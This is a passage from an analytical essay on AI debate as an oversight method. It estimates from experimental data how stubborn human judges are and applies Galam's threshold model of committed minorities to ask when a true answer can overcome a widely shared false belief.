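The percentages are also per debate, not per judge. Each judge took part in about nine debates, and judges kept their answer in 74% of debates overall. If every judge had the same 74% chance of keeping their answer each time, about 7% of them would never have switched, even if none were stubborn. Rahman and colleagues have released their data, so someone could count the judges who never switched. A share much larger than 7% would be better evidence of stubbornness than anything in the table.

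### Judges with nobody on their side

In a debate, one debater always defends the judge's first answer, but in a consultancy the only AI may argue against it, which is a harder test of stubbornness. The table shows how often judges switched answers in each situation.

| First answer | Debate | Consultant argued against it | Consultant argued for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 15% | 51% | 10% |
| Wrong | 45% | 75% | 19% |

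Judges gave up half of their right answers when a consultant argued against them, compared with 15% in debates. Most of the judges who kept their right answers in debates could therefore probably have been talked out of them, and many would have been if no one had answered the opposing case.

The last column is odd, because these judges abandoned an answer that the consultant had just defended. Some may have distrusted the consultant, and others may have answered carelessly. A stubborn judge who answers carelessly might occasionally appear to change sides, so the limits on stubbornness are approximate.

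Rahman and colleagues also chose debate judges who had engaged thoughtfully in the consultancies. These judges are probably less stubborn than the public, so an upper limit on their stubbornness may be too low for other judges.

### The threshold with real figures

Galam also solves the threshold equation for k, the probability that a tie goes to the true answer. With stubborn shares a for the true answer and b for the false one, the true answer ends above half when

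k > (1 − 2a) / (2(1 − a − b)).

If every mainstream judge who kept an answer was stubborn, a is 0.56 and b is 0.20. The true answer then permanently has the support of more than half the population, so it wins whatever the bias. If only half of those judges were stubborn, a is 0.28 and b is 0.10, and the true answer wins only if k is above about 0.36. At k = 0.30 it would lose, ending with about 43% support.

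The consultancies give a similar result without an arbitrary halving. When the consultant opposed a mainstream judge's first answer, the judge kept a right answer in 26% of sessions and a wrong one in 8%. Treating all of these judges as stubborn also gives a minimum k of 0.36. The minimum is 0.26 for sceptical judges, who kept right answers more often. Some of the judges who held out were surely movable too, so the real minimums are probably higher.

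This is an illustration, because these judges never met in pairs. The same threshold would apply if one randomly chosen judge decided each debate, where k is the share of movable judges' verdicts that favor the true answer. But the judges in this experiment chose the true answer 70% of the time after debate, so they had no general bias against the truth to offset.

The technology debates of Carro and colleagues come closer to a case of shared false belief. The next table pools all the judges who answered the same question before and after reading a debate, including those who later discussed it. It gives the lowest k at which the true answer reaches half, first assuming that everyone who kept their answer was stubborn, then assuming that half of them were.

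| Judges | Kept a right answer | Kept a wrong answer | Lowest k, all stubborn | Lowest k, half stubborn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 claims, mainstream | 56% | 20% | 0 | 0.36 |
| COVID-19 claims, sceptical | 51% | 20% | 0 | 0.38 |
| Technologies, true general belief | 57% | 22% | 0 | 0.36 |
| Technologies, false general belief | 20% | 48% | 0.94 | 0.61 |

In the last row, stubbornness helps the wrong side. Most of these 143 judges started with the wrong answer, so most of those who kept their answer stayed wrong. If half of them were stubborn, the true answer would need to win 61% of ties to match the wrong one.

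If these judges instead broke ties against the truth, with k = 0.30, the true answer would need 39% of all judges to be stubborn for it, but it would have 10%. Only 28% of the judges started with the right answer, so it would lose even if all of them became stubborn. This limit applies to any widely shared false belief, because the more common the belief is, the fewer people hold the true answer and can stubbornly defend it. For a misconception like the one about mirrors, stubborn supporters of the truth would probably have to come from outside the original pool of judges.

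### Experiments with committed minorities

In *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) measured how large a stubborn minority must be to overturn a convention. They put 194 people into ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, random pairs looked at a picture of a face and each person typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Once a whole group had settled on one name, the researchers added confederates who always used a different one.

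In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25%, on average only 6% of the other participants were using the new name by the end. The new name won a majority in all five groups with 25% to 31% confederates, and uptake ranged from 72% to 100% in those with 25% to 27%. In one pair of groups, a single extra confederate made the difference between failure and success.

Galam's formula also gives a threshold of 25% if k is 1/3 and nobody is stubborn on the other side, but this agreement is a coincidence. With that k, his pair model predicts that a stubborn minority of 20% would raise total support to 40%, and one of 25% would raise it to half. In the experiment, minorities below the threshold achieved almost nothing and those above it won over most of the group. That looks more like the tipping points Galam finds in groups of three or more, even though the participants met in pairs.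 They remembered earlier partners and chose the name most likely to match the next one, whereas people in Galam's pair model have no memory.

Centola and colleagues stress that the 25% threshold is not universal. In their model, it is lower when people remember fewer past interactions, and a bias towards the established name raises it only slightly.

A later experiment had a less clear-cut result. Ye, Zino and colleagues (2021), in *Collective patterns of social diffusion are shaped by individual inertia and trend-seeking*, formed 20 groups of 12, each with two to four computer players. The computer players first helped to establish one option and then switched permanently to the other. The human players could see how many had chosen each option in the previous round, and they shared a bonus only if the whole group agreed. Sixteen groups switched completely to the new option, but at least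 one group with 25% computer players did not.

This experiment also shows how easily slow updating can be mistaken for stubbornness. About 67% of the human players hardly ever switched, and many changed only when the new option was about to win. An observer who stopped the game early would have mistaken most of them for Galam's inflexibles. Yet in the 16 groups that adopted the new option, every one of these players eventually chose it.

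The threshold for change varies widely across studies. *The Pareto effect in tipping social networks* (Everall, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2025) found that change typically occurs when around 25% of people take part, with a range of 10% to 43%, and that it may not happen at all if people resist. But in the model in *Group interactions modulate critical mass dynamics in social convention* (Iacopini, Petri and colleagues, 2021), a very small minority can succeed if people are reluctant to change their views, so reluctance doesn't always protect a majority. The size of the groups in which people meet also affects the result.

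The closest parallel to the offset threshold comes from AI models. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024) studied how populations of language models settle on names, and found that the models favoured some names from the start. Overturning a favoured name took a larger committed minority, as Galam's model would predict. In populations of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the bias was so strong that the models abandoned a less favoured convention without any committed minority.

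None of these experiments had a correct option. Participants switched because they were paid to match other people, and a judge who is trying to find the true answer has no such reason to copy a stubborn minority. Developers would give judges that reason if they paid them for agreeing with each other. In that case, 25% might be a reasonable first guess for the share of stubborn judges that could take over a panel, whether they were right or wrong.

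### What stubbornness costs

Debate makes judges more accurate only by changing their minds. In the COVID-19 debates, judges corrected 74 wrong answers and abandoned 43 right ones. If a random quarter of the judges had been stubborn, they would on average have avoided about 11 of the new errors but missed 18 or 19 of the corrections. The trade-off would have been worse in Carro and colleagues' technology debates where judges then answered alone, since those judges made 19 corrections and only four new errors.

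Stubbornness would help if only the judges who started out right were stubborn. If no mainstream judge had abandoned a right answer and the same wrong answers had still been corrected, accuracy after debate would have been 79.7% instead of 71.1%. If only the judges who started out wrong had kept their answers, it would have been 55.6%. But developers who could tell these two groups apart would already know the answer and would not need the debate. Confidence isn't a safe way to tell them apart, since about 30% of the most confident first answers were wrong.

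Stubborn judges also teach the debaters less, even when they always vote for the true answer, because they reward poor explanations as much as clear ones. If the debaters choose which answer to defend, these votes still encourage them to choose the true one.

Galam observes that a side trying to win a public debate by making some people stubborn might have to overstate its arguments, which he says could raise ethical questions. Developers who persuaded some judges in advance that a question was settled would be doing much the same thing. If the developers were wrong, the debate could no longer correct those judges.

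### Other ways to offset a shared belief

Recruiting judges who lean the other way has nearly the same effect as adding stubborn ones. Under the formula for a single judge, judges with a sensitivity d′ of 1 and a 70:30 prior favouring the wrong answer are right 36% of the time, while judges with the opposite prior are right 91% of the time. The true answer wins half the verdicts when the second group makes up 25% of the pool. If the added judges were stubborn and always voted for the truth, 21% would be enough.

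The small difference in numbers gives some protection against choosing the wrong recruits. If the original judges' prior was correct, the added judges favour the false answer. Accuracy then falls from 91% to 78% with opposed judges, who lean towards that answer, and to 72% with stubborn judges, who defend it. The fall is smaller with opposed judges because they can still change their minds when the honest side argues well.

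If no suitable judges lean the other way, developers can at least protect the few who reach an unpopular verdict. Collecting verdicts before any discussion stops the majority from persuading those judges to switch. Rewarding debaters by their share of the votes, as Kenton and colleagues did with repeated verdicts from one AI judge, ensures that minority votes still count. With seven of the judges described above, the true answer would win a majority vote 22% of the time but would receive 36% of the votes on average, so training on vote share would still favour the false answer, but less strongly.

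Developers could also record the judges' priors and send a question to experts whenever at least two of the seven judges vote against the shared prior. If the judges' impressions are independent, this rule would send experts 79% of the questions on which the prior is wrong and only 12% of those on which it is right. It doesn't need stubborn judges, because it relies on those the debate has persuaded to give up their prior. It would work less well if a poorly argued debate left all seven judges unpersuaded, or if the experts held the same false belief.
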